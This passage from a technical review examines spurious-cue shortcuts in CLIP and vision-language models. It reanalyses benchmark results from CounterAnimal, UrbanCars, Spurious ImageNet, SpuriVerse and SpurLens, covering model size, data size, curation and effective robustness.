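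Two studies seem to disagree about model size. Wang and colleagues found that larger models had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and found almost no link between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The rank correlation was 0.05, where 1 would mean that accuracy always rises with size. The rank correlation between worst-group accuracy and the amount of training data was higher, at 0.41.

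The table compares the two benchmarks for encoders that learned from LAION-2B, listed roughly from smallest to largest.

| Encoder | Drop on CounterAnimal | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 24.2 | 66.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 20.0 | 67.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 13.5 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 78.4% |

The benchmarks give mostly consistent results for these models. Accuracy on UrbanCars also tends to rise with model size, although ViT-H/14 scores very low. The near-zero correlation therefore depends on the other models in the larger study and on how UrbanCars works.

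### Two cues at once

Li and colleagues, who also made the ImageNet-W watermark test, built UrbanCars because Waterbirds has only one misleading cue. They pasted a car onto the centre of each scene and a smaller object to its right. The car is either an "urban" model, such as a sedan, or a "country" model, such as a pickup. The scene may be an alley or a forest road, and the object may be a stop sign or a cow.

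In the training set, each cue matches the car 95% of the time, independently of the other. Both cues therefore match in 90.25% of the pictures (0.95 × 0.95), and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, scene and object are equally common.

A ResNet-50 trained on this data in the standard way scored 97.6% on the usual mix of pictures. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower when only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower when only the object was, and 69.2 points lower when both were. Li and colleagues recommend reporting these three drops separately because worst-group accuracy reflects only the pictures in which both cues are misleading.

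Sarridis and colleagues nevertheless used worst-group accuracy for their zero-shot tests. Their prompts described urban cars as "compact", "sports" or "sedan" and country cars as "truck", "jeep" or "pickup". These words don't fit the labels very well. In the list of car models that Li and colleagues published, only 23 of the 68 country models are pickups or Jeeps, and most of the rest are vans and other SUVs. CLIP therefore has to match a Honda minivan to a word like "truck" or "compact". If it matches such vehicles to "compact", accuracy on country cars will be low even if the scenery has no effect.

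The list also counts the Aston Martin V8 Vantage coupé as an urban car and the convertible as a country car, which appears to be a mistake.

### Does scaling lower accuracy by 4.2 points?

A correlation across 194 models can hide the effect of size, because small and large models often differ in other ways. For example, the small models in the MobileCLIP2 family have the highest average on UrbanCars (80.1%), but most of them learned from unusually good data. To isolate the effect of size, Sarridis and colleagues compared every pair of models within 11 groups whose members differ in size but share a model family, training dataset, image resolution and patch size.

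This gave 26 comparisons. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On UrbanCars it did better in 12, worse in 13 and equally well in one, and it scored 4.2 points lower on average. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

The first thing to check is how precise each score is, which depends on the number of pictures in a group. Li and colleagues write that the test set has 500 images, which would be about 62 per group. The scores themselves point to 1,000, or 125 per group. Of the 29 scores in the comparisons, 25 are whole multiples of 0.8, which is what one picture in 125 is worth. The other four fit averages over two or three versions of a model. (The figure of 500 may be the number per class.)

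If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{125}}$$

which is 4.5 points when $p$ is 50% and 3.6 points when it is 80%. Taking the lowest of eight groups adds a bias. A model with a true accuracy of 80% on every group would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 75%, because one group usually comes out low by chance.

Chance can't explain most of the individual changes, though. Accuracy falls by 24 points from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 on LAION-2B, and rises by almost 30 from ViT-H/14 to ViT-bigG/14. Across the 26 comparisons, the changes have a standard deviation of about 24 points. The comparisons aren't independent, since the same model often appears in several pairs, but even if they were, the average change of −4.2 points would have a standard error of 4.8 and be indistinguishable from zero.

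The average also combines model families with different results. SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained on Google's WebLI dataset, account for 9 of the 26 comparisons. The larger model did worse by an average of 14.9 points in those 9 and better by an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each group gives a larger overall decline of 10.8 points, with a standard error of about 5.6. But five of the six groups with a decline are SigLIP or SigLIP 2 groups, and three of those five contain SigLIP 2 models at different image resolutions.

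There is some evidence that larger SigLIP models do worse on UrbanCars with these prompts, but not that larger CLIP models do worse in general. A badly placed threshold between "urban" and "country" may partly explain the lower scores. The largest SigLIP 2 model scored 50.4% with images 256 pixels wide and 73.6% with images 384 pixels wide, although its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.5% to 85.0%. Sharper images may make the car easier to recognise, but a small shift in the threshold could also produce this jump. Accuracies for all eight groups would help show which explanation is right, but Sarridis and colleagues report only the lowest.

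The results for CelebA are also mixed. Model size and worst-group accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.48 across all the models, but the larger model did worse in 16 of the 26 matched comparisons, by 0.6 points on average. Larger models in the full collection also tend to have more training data, which could explain the difference.

### What does more data bring?

The correlation of 0.41 between data size and accuracy on UrbanCars comes partly from models that had too little data to recognise much. The table gives averages for models trained on two families of web data. CommonPool is the pool of image-text pairs from the web from which DataComp was selected.

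| Training data | Image-caption pairs | ImageNet accuracy | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 13 million | 3.8% | 21.2% |
| CommonPool | 128 million | 23.8% | 40.7% |
| CommonPool | 1 billion | 54.0% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | 74.7% | 60.8% |
| LAION | 400 million | 67.4% | 60.3% |
| LAION | 2 billion | 71.8% | 62.2% |

Increasing the data from 13 million to 1 billion pairs raised UrbanCars accuracy by 41 points. A further increase of almost thirteenfold lowered it slightly, even though ImageNet accuracy rose by another 21 points. The models in the first row barely recognise anything, so their results are weak evidence about shortcuts.

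LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but models trained on it score only 1.9 points higher on average. The two averages cover different mixtures of encoders, so comparisons of the same encoder are more informative. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 67.2% for ViT-B/16 and from 52.0% to 66.0% for ViT-B/32 with the larger dataset.

On CounterAnimal, the same increase in data reduced the drop from 20.9 to 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 and from 17.6 to 16.0 for ViT-L/14. Even these small gains may overstate the benefit of LAION-2B, because Wang and colleagues selected the hard photographs using a model trained on LAION-400M. They suggest that a larger dataset may contain the same biases.

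Longer training on the same data can help about as much. A ViT-g/14 that saw 12 billion examples from LAION-2B, counting repeats, had a drop of 15.3 points on CounterAnimal, while a version that saw 34 billion had a drop of 13.5 points.

### How much credit does curation deserve?

Both studies report better results for models trained on curated data. On CounterAnimal, replacing LAION-2B with DFN-2B reduced the drop from 20.0 to 14.4 points for ViT-B/16 and from 16.0 to 10.2 for ViT-L/14. DFN-2B is similar in size to LAION-2B but was filtered using a network trained to score image-caption pairs. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues report average scores of 78.7% for DFNDR-2B, a dataset based on the same approach, and 54.1% for CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they call unfiltered. They attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone".

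Other comparisons in the same study don't support that conclusion.

| Training data | Number of pairs | Average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 2 billion | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 5 billion | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 2 billion | 62.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 1 billion | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 2.5 billion | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 400 million | 47.5% |

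Models trained on the curated datasets DFN-2B and DataComp-1B do no better than those trained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on MetaCLIP-400M, which is also curated, score 13 points below those trained on LAION-400M. CommonCrawl-2.5B is probably filtered too, because the public models trained on a Common Crawl dataset of that size come from the MetaCLIP project, which selects data to balance the concepts it covers.

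DFNDR-2B differs from DFN-2B in more than its selection of pairs. It includes information from stronger models, added through "dataset reinforcement", and most of the models trained on it have a different design, MobileCLIP2. The gap between DFNDR-2B and DFN-2B accounts for about 16 of the 25 points, so filtering alone can't explain those 16.

On CounterAnimal, the filter could help without weakening any link between animals and backgrounds. All 45 animals are ImageNet classes, and some filters favour images that resemble ImageNet's, including one of the CommonPool filters described earlier. Data filtered this way would contain more useful examples of these animals. ViT-B/16's accuracy was 12 points higher even on the easy photographs when it was trained on DFN-2B instead of LAION-2B.

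A fairer experiment would use different filters to select equally large samples from one pool, then train a separate copy of the same encoder on each sample for the same number of steps. One sample could be chosen to balance the backgrounds of each animal. If general filtering works by weakening shortcuts, it should help most with photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds.

### Effective robustness

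An accuracy drop can shrink simply because a model gets better overall. A model that gets nearly every easy photograph right usually gets most of the hard ones right too. Effective robustness corrects for this by comparing a model's accuracy on hard photographs with what its accuracy on easy ones would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness} = a_{\text{hard}} - \beta(a_{\text{easy}})$$

Here $\beta$ is a trend fitted to a set of baseline models. A straight line through the published scores of the 15 ImageNet models gives $\beta(a) = 1.485a - 52.7$, with accuracies in per cent. On this line, each extra point on the easy photographs comes with about 1.5 extra points on the hard ones, so the drop shrinks by about half a point without any change in effective robustness.

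| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | −2.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | −3.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | −1.5 |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | −2.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | −0.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 | +0.7 |
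| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | −3.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 | −3.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 | −1.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 | +0.3 |

When CLIP is trained on LAION-2B, the drop is 9.4 points smaller for ViT-bigG/14 than for ViT-B/16. The trend line for ImageNet models predicts 7.0 of those points from the larger model's higher accuracy on easy photographs, which leaves an improvement of 2.4 points. That improvement depends on including AlexNet, the oldest and weakest of the ImageNet models. Without it, the line is steeper, and effective robustness is −0.8 for the smaller CLIP model and −1.5 for the larger. Among models trained on OpenAI's data, the larger encoder does worse whether or not AlexNet is included.

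Wang and colleagues also examined effective robustness and concluded that larger models and better data still help much more than larger datasets. The scores support this only weakly. DFN-2B improves effective robustness over LAION-2B by 1.6 points for ViT-L/14 but not at all for ViT-B/16. The odds of a correct answer, which don't depend on a fitted line, also provide little evidence that better data helps. For ViT-L/14, the odds are about 2.4 times as high on easy photographs as on hard ones, whether the model was trained on LAION-2B or DFN-2B.

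ImageNet models aren't a neutral baseline, since they trained on labelled examples of these animals. But that mostly affects whether CLIP models fall above or below the line, and matters less for comparisons between CLIP models. Low effective robustness also doesn't make a more accurate model less useful. ViT-bigG/14 is 24 points more accurate than ViT-B/16 on the hard photographs, but it isn't clearly less sensitive to whatever makes them hard, which may not be the background.

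### Why the two studies disagree

The LAION-2B results and the SigLIP comparisons suggest that the mix of models explains part of the disagreement. The metrics also differ. CounterAnimal compares two backgrounds for the same animal and averages over 45 animals, so a bias toward one class affects it less than it affects the score of the lowest-scoring of eight groups in a two-class task.

The second cue may matter most. Sarridis and colleagues also calculated rank correlations separately for pictures with different misleading cues.

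| UrbanCars pictures | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue misleads | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Only the background misleads | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Only the object misleads | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both cues mislead | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models do better almost as consistently when only the background is misleading as when nothing is. This case is the closest to CounterAnimal, and the two studies agree on it. The link between model size and performance weakens mainly when the extra object is misleading. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models get better at exploiting context. A more specific explanation is that a weak model may not recognise the extra object well enough to be misled by it, because the object is only a quarter as wide as the picture.

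Similarly, in SCAM, a misleading word on a note in the image lowered accuracy more for the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B than for the smaller encoders, probably because the larger model is better at recognizing text.

The watermark shortcut is about as strong in larger CLIP models trained on more data. Li and colleagues found pictures of cartons with Chinese watermarks in LAION, then added a similar watermark to ImageNet photographs. This raised zero-shot accuracy on cartons by 12 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M, 16 for a ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B and 12 for a larger model also trained on LAION-2B. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so these gains amount to six or eight pictures.

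*Concept Regions Matter* provides a third test of backgrounds, using COVAR's edited images. Among models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy rose from 59.7% with ViT-L/14 to 61.6% with the larger ViT-bigG/14, but background-driven errors stayed at 6.8% of all images. When the objects were smaller, that share fell from 24.8% to 21.7%, so the larger model did slightly better where backgrounds mattered most. These figures rely on heat maps, which probably miss many background-driven errors.

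Smaller image patches help on both main benchmarks. On UrbanCars, models with 16-pixel patches beat matched models with 32-pixel patches in six of seven comparisons, by 6.8 points on average over all seven. On CounterAnimal, they have smaller drops with every training dataset that allows the comparison. Smaller patches give the model more detail about the car or the animal, but also about a second object, such as a cow beside the car. Researchers could separate these effects by enlarging the second object in UrbanCars. If it misleads small models less often only because they can't detect it clearly, the larger version should mislead them as often as it misleads large models.

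## How else can the shortcuts of a web-trained model be found?

Waterbirds and CelebA each test one correlation that researchers chose in advance. Several other methods examine the model or its mistakes to find cues, and they have found hundreds of possible ones, from company logos to bird feeders. However, none of the five studies below traced a cue to the web data used to train a CLIP model, and some of the cues probably come from ImageNet.

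To establish that a model learned a shortcut from the web, researchers would have to show that the cue causes errors and that it co-occurs with the label in the web data. If the cue also causes errors in models that weren't used to find it, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

| Method | Does the cue cause errors? | Is it in the training data? | Does it mislead other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
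| Searching an ImageNet network for suspicious components | Yes, the cue alone triggers the answer | Yes for one cue, in ImageNet | Yes |
| Tracing CLIP's answers to components of its embedding | Confirmed in one medical example | Not checked | Yes, to varying degrees |
| Explaining why two images look similar to CLIP | Yes for logos, unclear for faces | Not checked for web data | Not checked for other general CLIP models |
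| Collecting the errors of a larger model | Probably for most cues | Not checked | Yes |
| Ranking photographs by a suspected cue | Probably, but the photographs differ in other ways | Not checked | Each model gets its own search |

### Pictures that show only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for cues that are enough on their own to make an ImageNet network name a class. Their dataset, Spurious ImageNet (2023), came from the following search:

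1. For each class, they ran a principal component analysis on the features that a ResNet-50 uses to recognise it. The components describe the main ways in which the class's training pictures differ from one another.
2. For each of the main components, a program altered a plain grey image to activate the component as strongly as possible. The researchers kept the ten components per class whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to that class.
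3. A person looked at the generated image and the five training pictures that activated the component most, with heat maps. If they mainly showed something other than the object, the component counted as spurious.
4. For 100 of the cues, the researchers collected 75 photographs each that showed the cue without the object. At least two of four ImageNet networks had to name the class anyway.

Checking all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours and found 322 spurious components in 230 classes. They include bird feeders for hummingbirds, graffiti for freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. The networks classified feeders with bees on them as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a class for bees.

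This is strong evidence that the cue causes the error, since the picture contains no hummingbird to explain the answer. The cue probably comes from ImageNet, where the researchers found that about 15% of hummingbird pictures show a feeder and another 15% show part of one. But the method misses cues that matter only in combination with the object, such as snow that changes the model's answer from "brown bear" to "polar bear".

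Neuhaus and colleagues compared models by computing how well each one's probability for a class separates real pictures of the class from pictures of the cue alone. They report this as an AUC, so 0.88 means that a picture of the cue alone gets a higher probability than a real picture of the class in 12% of comparisons.

| Model | Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | None beyond ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
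| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 88.6% | 0.921 |

The models pretrained on LAION resist the cues better than ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet, but no better than models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes. Some of the cues, including bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes of their own in ImageNet-21k, so a model can learn to name them separately.

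The LAION models in the table must have been fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, because their accuracy of about 88% is far above what zero-shot CLIP models trained on LAION-2B usually reach. They could have learned the cues during fine-tuning.

Hosseini and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that web-trained models share these cues. They showed the 7,500 photographs to language models that accept images and asked whether the missing object was there. LLaVA, whose image encoder comes from CLIP, wrongly answered "yes" for 12.5% of these photographs, compared with 2.2% of random ImageNet pictures. GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

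### Tracing CLIP's answers to components

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked inside CLIP itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each image's representation as a sum of components:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of component $j$, $a_j$ is how strongly the image activates it, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder has 30,000 components, but at most 64 are active for any image. To find out what a component stands for, the researchers looked at the pictures that activate it most.

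They then estimated how much each component adds to the similarity $y$ between an image and a prompt. This is the change in $y$ from setting the component to zero, which they approximate with a derivative:

$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

To find failures, they measured each component's usual contribution in about 200 training pictures of an ImageNet class. They then selected pictures of other things that also closely matched the class prompt. If a component's contribution was more than three standard deviations above its usual level, they inspected the pictures by hand.

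They did this for a ViT-B/16 and found 232 failures, which involved words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), writing in the picture, or a spurious visual cue. For each failure, they measured the AUC for telling true pictures of the class from the misleading ones, and tested whether fuller prompts improved it.

| Kind of failure | Number found | Change in AUC with fuller prompts |
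|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound names | 78 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |

Two-thirds of the failures are therefore about what a name means. Better prompts help to separate these failures from shortcuts. A fuller description can explain which kind of crane the user wants, but it did not measurably help with spurious visual cues. The standard error of the change for those cues is 0.012, so any average benefit must be small.

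Dreyer and colleagues also compared zero-shot CLIP with linear classifiers trained on its image embeddings. Zero-shot CLIP resisted spurious cues better, but did worse on ambiguous names and on text in images. The way they selected the test pictures favours this result. They included ambiguous names and text only if these misled zero-shot CLIP, and the linear classifiers don't use class names. The test of spurious cues may put the linear classifiers at a disadvantage, because it includes 50 cues from Spurious ImageNet, which had to mislead networks trained on ImageNet's labels. The linear classifiers were trained on the same labels and could have learned the same cues.

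Six other CLIP models, trained on LAION, DataComp and DFN-5B, all showed these failures to varying degrees, though larger models generally did better.

The method can easily miss shortcuts that rely on common backgrounds, because it flags a component only if its contribution is unusual for the class. Suppose that water adds 0.03 to the similarity in a typical gull photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An empty harbour where water adds 0.05 is only two standard deviations above the average, so the method would not flag it. The more consistently CLIP uses water to recognise gulls, the less likely the method is to flag water as unusual. The autoencoder may also lack a component for a cue that is common on the web but rare in ImageNet, because it learned its components from ImageNet pictures.

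A component's contribution also does not directly prove that the visible cue causes an error, because one component can respond to several things. The researchers tested whether the cue caused errors in one medical example, a linear classifier trained to detect melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. They found a component for reddish backgrounds that favoured "not melanoma". Adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. When they randomly varied the strength of the red component during training, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by only about 5 points.

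### What makes two images similar

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, named their study after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Their method doesn't need class names or prompts. It takes two images, $x$ and $x'$, that a model places close together and asks which parts of them account for the similarity:

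$$\Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(x') = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\, \Phi_k(x')$$

Here $\Phi_k(x)$ is the $k$th number in the image's embedding. For both images, the method traces each number back through the network to the pixels that produced it. It then combines the results into a map that links regions of one image to regions of the other.

OpenAI's ResNet-50 represented two pictures of garbage trucks as similar largely because both had a logo in the corner, and two pictures of people holding fish as similar largely because of the people's faces. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that text and faces are useful for matching images with captions, so CLIP's training amplifies them.

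To see whether this causes errors, they trained linear classifiers on the embeddings to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. They added the logo to every truck picture, and tested fish pictures with people separately from those without. The table compares CLIP with three other ResNet-50 encoders: one trained with ImageNet labels, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on images alone.

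| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | All fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| ImageNet labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% | 81.1% |

Only the logo changed, so it must have caused the additional errors. With the logo, CLIP classified 18 fewer of the 400 pictures correctly, and 55% of its wrong answers were "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Removing the five feature maps that respond most to text brought CLIP's accuracy with logos back to 85.0%.

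CLIP is 2.7 points less accurate on fish with people than on all fish, but the network trained with labels has a similar gap of 2.0 points. An explanation of similarity can show that CLIP responds to faces without showing that faces cause it to misclassify fish.

The truck result also doesn't show that CLIP learned to associate logos with garbage trucks from the web. CLIP's web training made the logo prominent in the embedding, but the linear classifier probably learned the association from ImageNet's labels, since such logos appear in its pictures of garbage trucks. A zero-shot test with the prompt "a photo of a garbage truck" would help show whether CLIP makes the association without those labels.

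The same problem affects their medical example. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model trained further on radiology images and captions, detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with 88.6% accuracy when both classes counted equally. The X-rays came from two collections, one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one hosted on GitHub. All the positive images came from GitHub, but 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH.

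In testing, the classifier made no mistakes on the 45 negatives from the NIH but gave false alarms for 10 of the 25 negatives from GitHub. Accuracy on the GitHub images alone was 75.2%. The explanations pointed to text-like markings on the X-rays, but the researchers didn't erase the markings to see whether the false alarms disappeared. The shortcut could have come from the way the two collections were combined, much as the shortcut in Waterbirds comes from its training set.

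### Questions that GPT-4o got wrong

*SpuriVerse* begins with mistakes on ordinary questions about pictures. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, confirmed each cue in five steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o suggested which cue might have caused each error. It accepted 1,717 errors as possible shortcuts, and human reviewers kept 194 of them.
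3. GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without. For example, it is sunny in both scenes, but in one of them somebody is holding an umbrella.
4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description.
5. The researchers kept a cue if it lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 cues, each with the original picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue. The matched pictures make this a good causal test, but ten pictures per side is a small sample. Suppose a cue had no effect and each model got half the pictures right. Any one model would still show a 30-point drop 13% of the time, and at least one of three would do so about a third of the time if their errors were independent. In fact, 64% of the candidates passed, so most of the cues are probably real, but some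 may not be.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 15.3% | 31.5% | 72.6% |
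| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

These models were current in mid-2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. GPT-4o's low score on the original pictures is also a result of the selection, because they all came from questions it had got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer test for models that weren't used in the selection, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, the ordinary questions in the last column are not matched to the others, so the gap between matched pictures with and without the cue would better measure how much the cue matters.

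Some of the 124 cues are not shortcuts in the usual sense either. One type of error is mistaking a mannequin for a real person, which may just be poor recognition because the two look alike.

Training Llama-3.2 on the generated pictures raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 80.0% on original pictures with cues it hadn't trained on, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions from 73.4% to 56.8%. The researchers suggest that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general, including ones it had relied on for ordinary questions. But the most tempting answer was wrong in every training picture, so the model may instead have learned to reject tempting answers. Testing it on the matched pictures without the cue would help tell these explanations apart.

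### Ranking photographs by a suspected cue

SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues' search method, uses only real photographs. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 items that often appear with it and discards any that are part of the object or hard to see. An object detector then scores every photograph for each remaining item. The researchers compare a model's accuracy on the 50 or 100 highest-scoring photographs with its accuracy on the same number of lowest-scoring ones, and report the item with the largest gap.

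People agreed with the detector about 90% of the time, so the ranking is fairly reliable. Choosing the largest gap is a bigger problem because some gap will appear by chance, as with the best and worst backgrounds in CounterAnimal. To measure this, the researchers put the photographs in random order 16 times and took the largest gap. The table shows average gaps in percentage points for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and for 100 ImageNet classes.

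| Model | COCO, suspected cue | COCO, random order | ImageNet, suspected cue | ImageNet, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

The suspected cues always produce larger gaps than random orders do, but random orders alone produce gaps more than half as large. A simple remedy would be to choose the cue using half of the photographs and measure the gap on the other half.

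The results for absent objects are harder to explain by chance. On COCO, LLaVA reported objects that weren't there in 21.8% of photographs with the strongest cue and 2.7% of those without it. For Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, the figures were 6.8% and 0.3%. One of LLaVA's strongest cues for "bird" is a feeder, which resembles the hummingbird cue in Spurious ImageNet, although the two searches started from different models.

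The photographs at the two ends of a ranking can differ in more than the cue. For example, a bird at a feeder may be closer to the camera than a bird in a tree. In a stricter test, the researchers removed the patches that contained the object before the image reached the model's vision encoder. On COCO, three models still reported the object in 35% to 40% of scenes with the cue and in 15% to 16% of scenes without it. The scenery was evidently enough to trigger the answer, though images with missing patches are unusual for the models.

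The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's image encoder to find out whether the encoder or the language model is responsible. The classifiers had an average gap of about 8 points, so the encoder alone can support a shortcut. But across 15 classes, their gaps correlated at only 0.25 with the full model's, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few classes.

SpurLens can only find cues that GPT-4 suggests and a detector can recognise. It would miss a corner logo unless GPT-4 had suggested one, and it excludes cues such as sunlight by design. However, it doesn't require access to the model's internals, so researchers could apply it to zero-shot CLIP by replacing the yes-or-no questions with ordinary prompts.

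### Looking for the cues in web data

The bird feeder would be a good first cue to trace to the web, because two of the searches found something similar. Researchers could check whether feeders appear more often in LAION images whose captions mention hummingbirds than in those whose captions mention other small birds. The same kind of comparison matters for the backgrounds in CounterAnimal. To test whether such a correlation causes the shortcut, the researchers could train two CLIP models on equally large samples of LAION, one of which leaves out pictures of hummingbirds at feeders. If CLIP learned the shortcut from those pictures, the model trained without them should be less likely to call an empty feeder a hummingbird.

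Cues without a name, such as a particular style of logo, are harder to count because neither captions nor object detectors identify them reliably. The autoencoder components that Dreyer and colleagues extracted could help. If one of them corresponds to a cue, a program can find the LAION images that activate it strongly and count how many have the class name in their captions.
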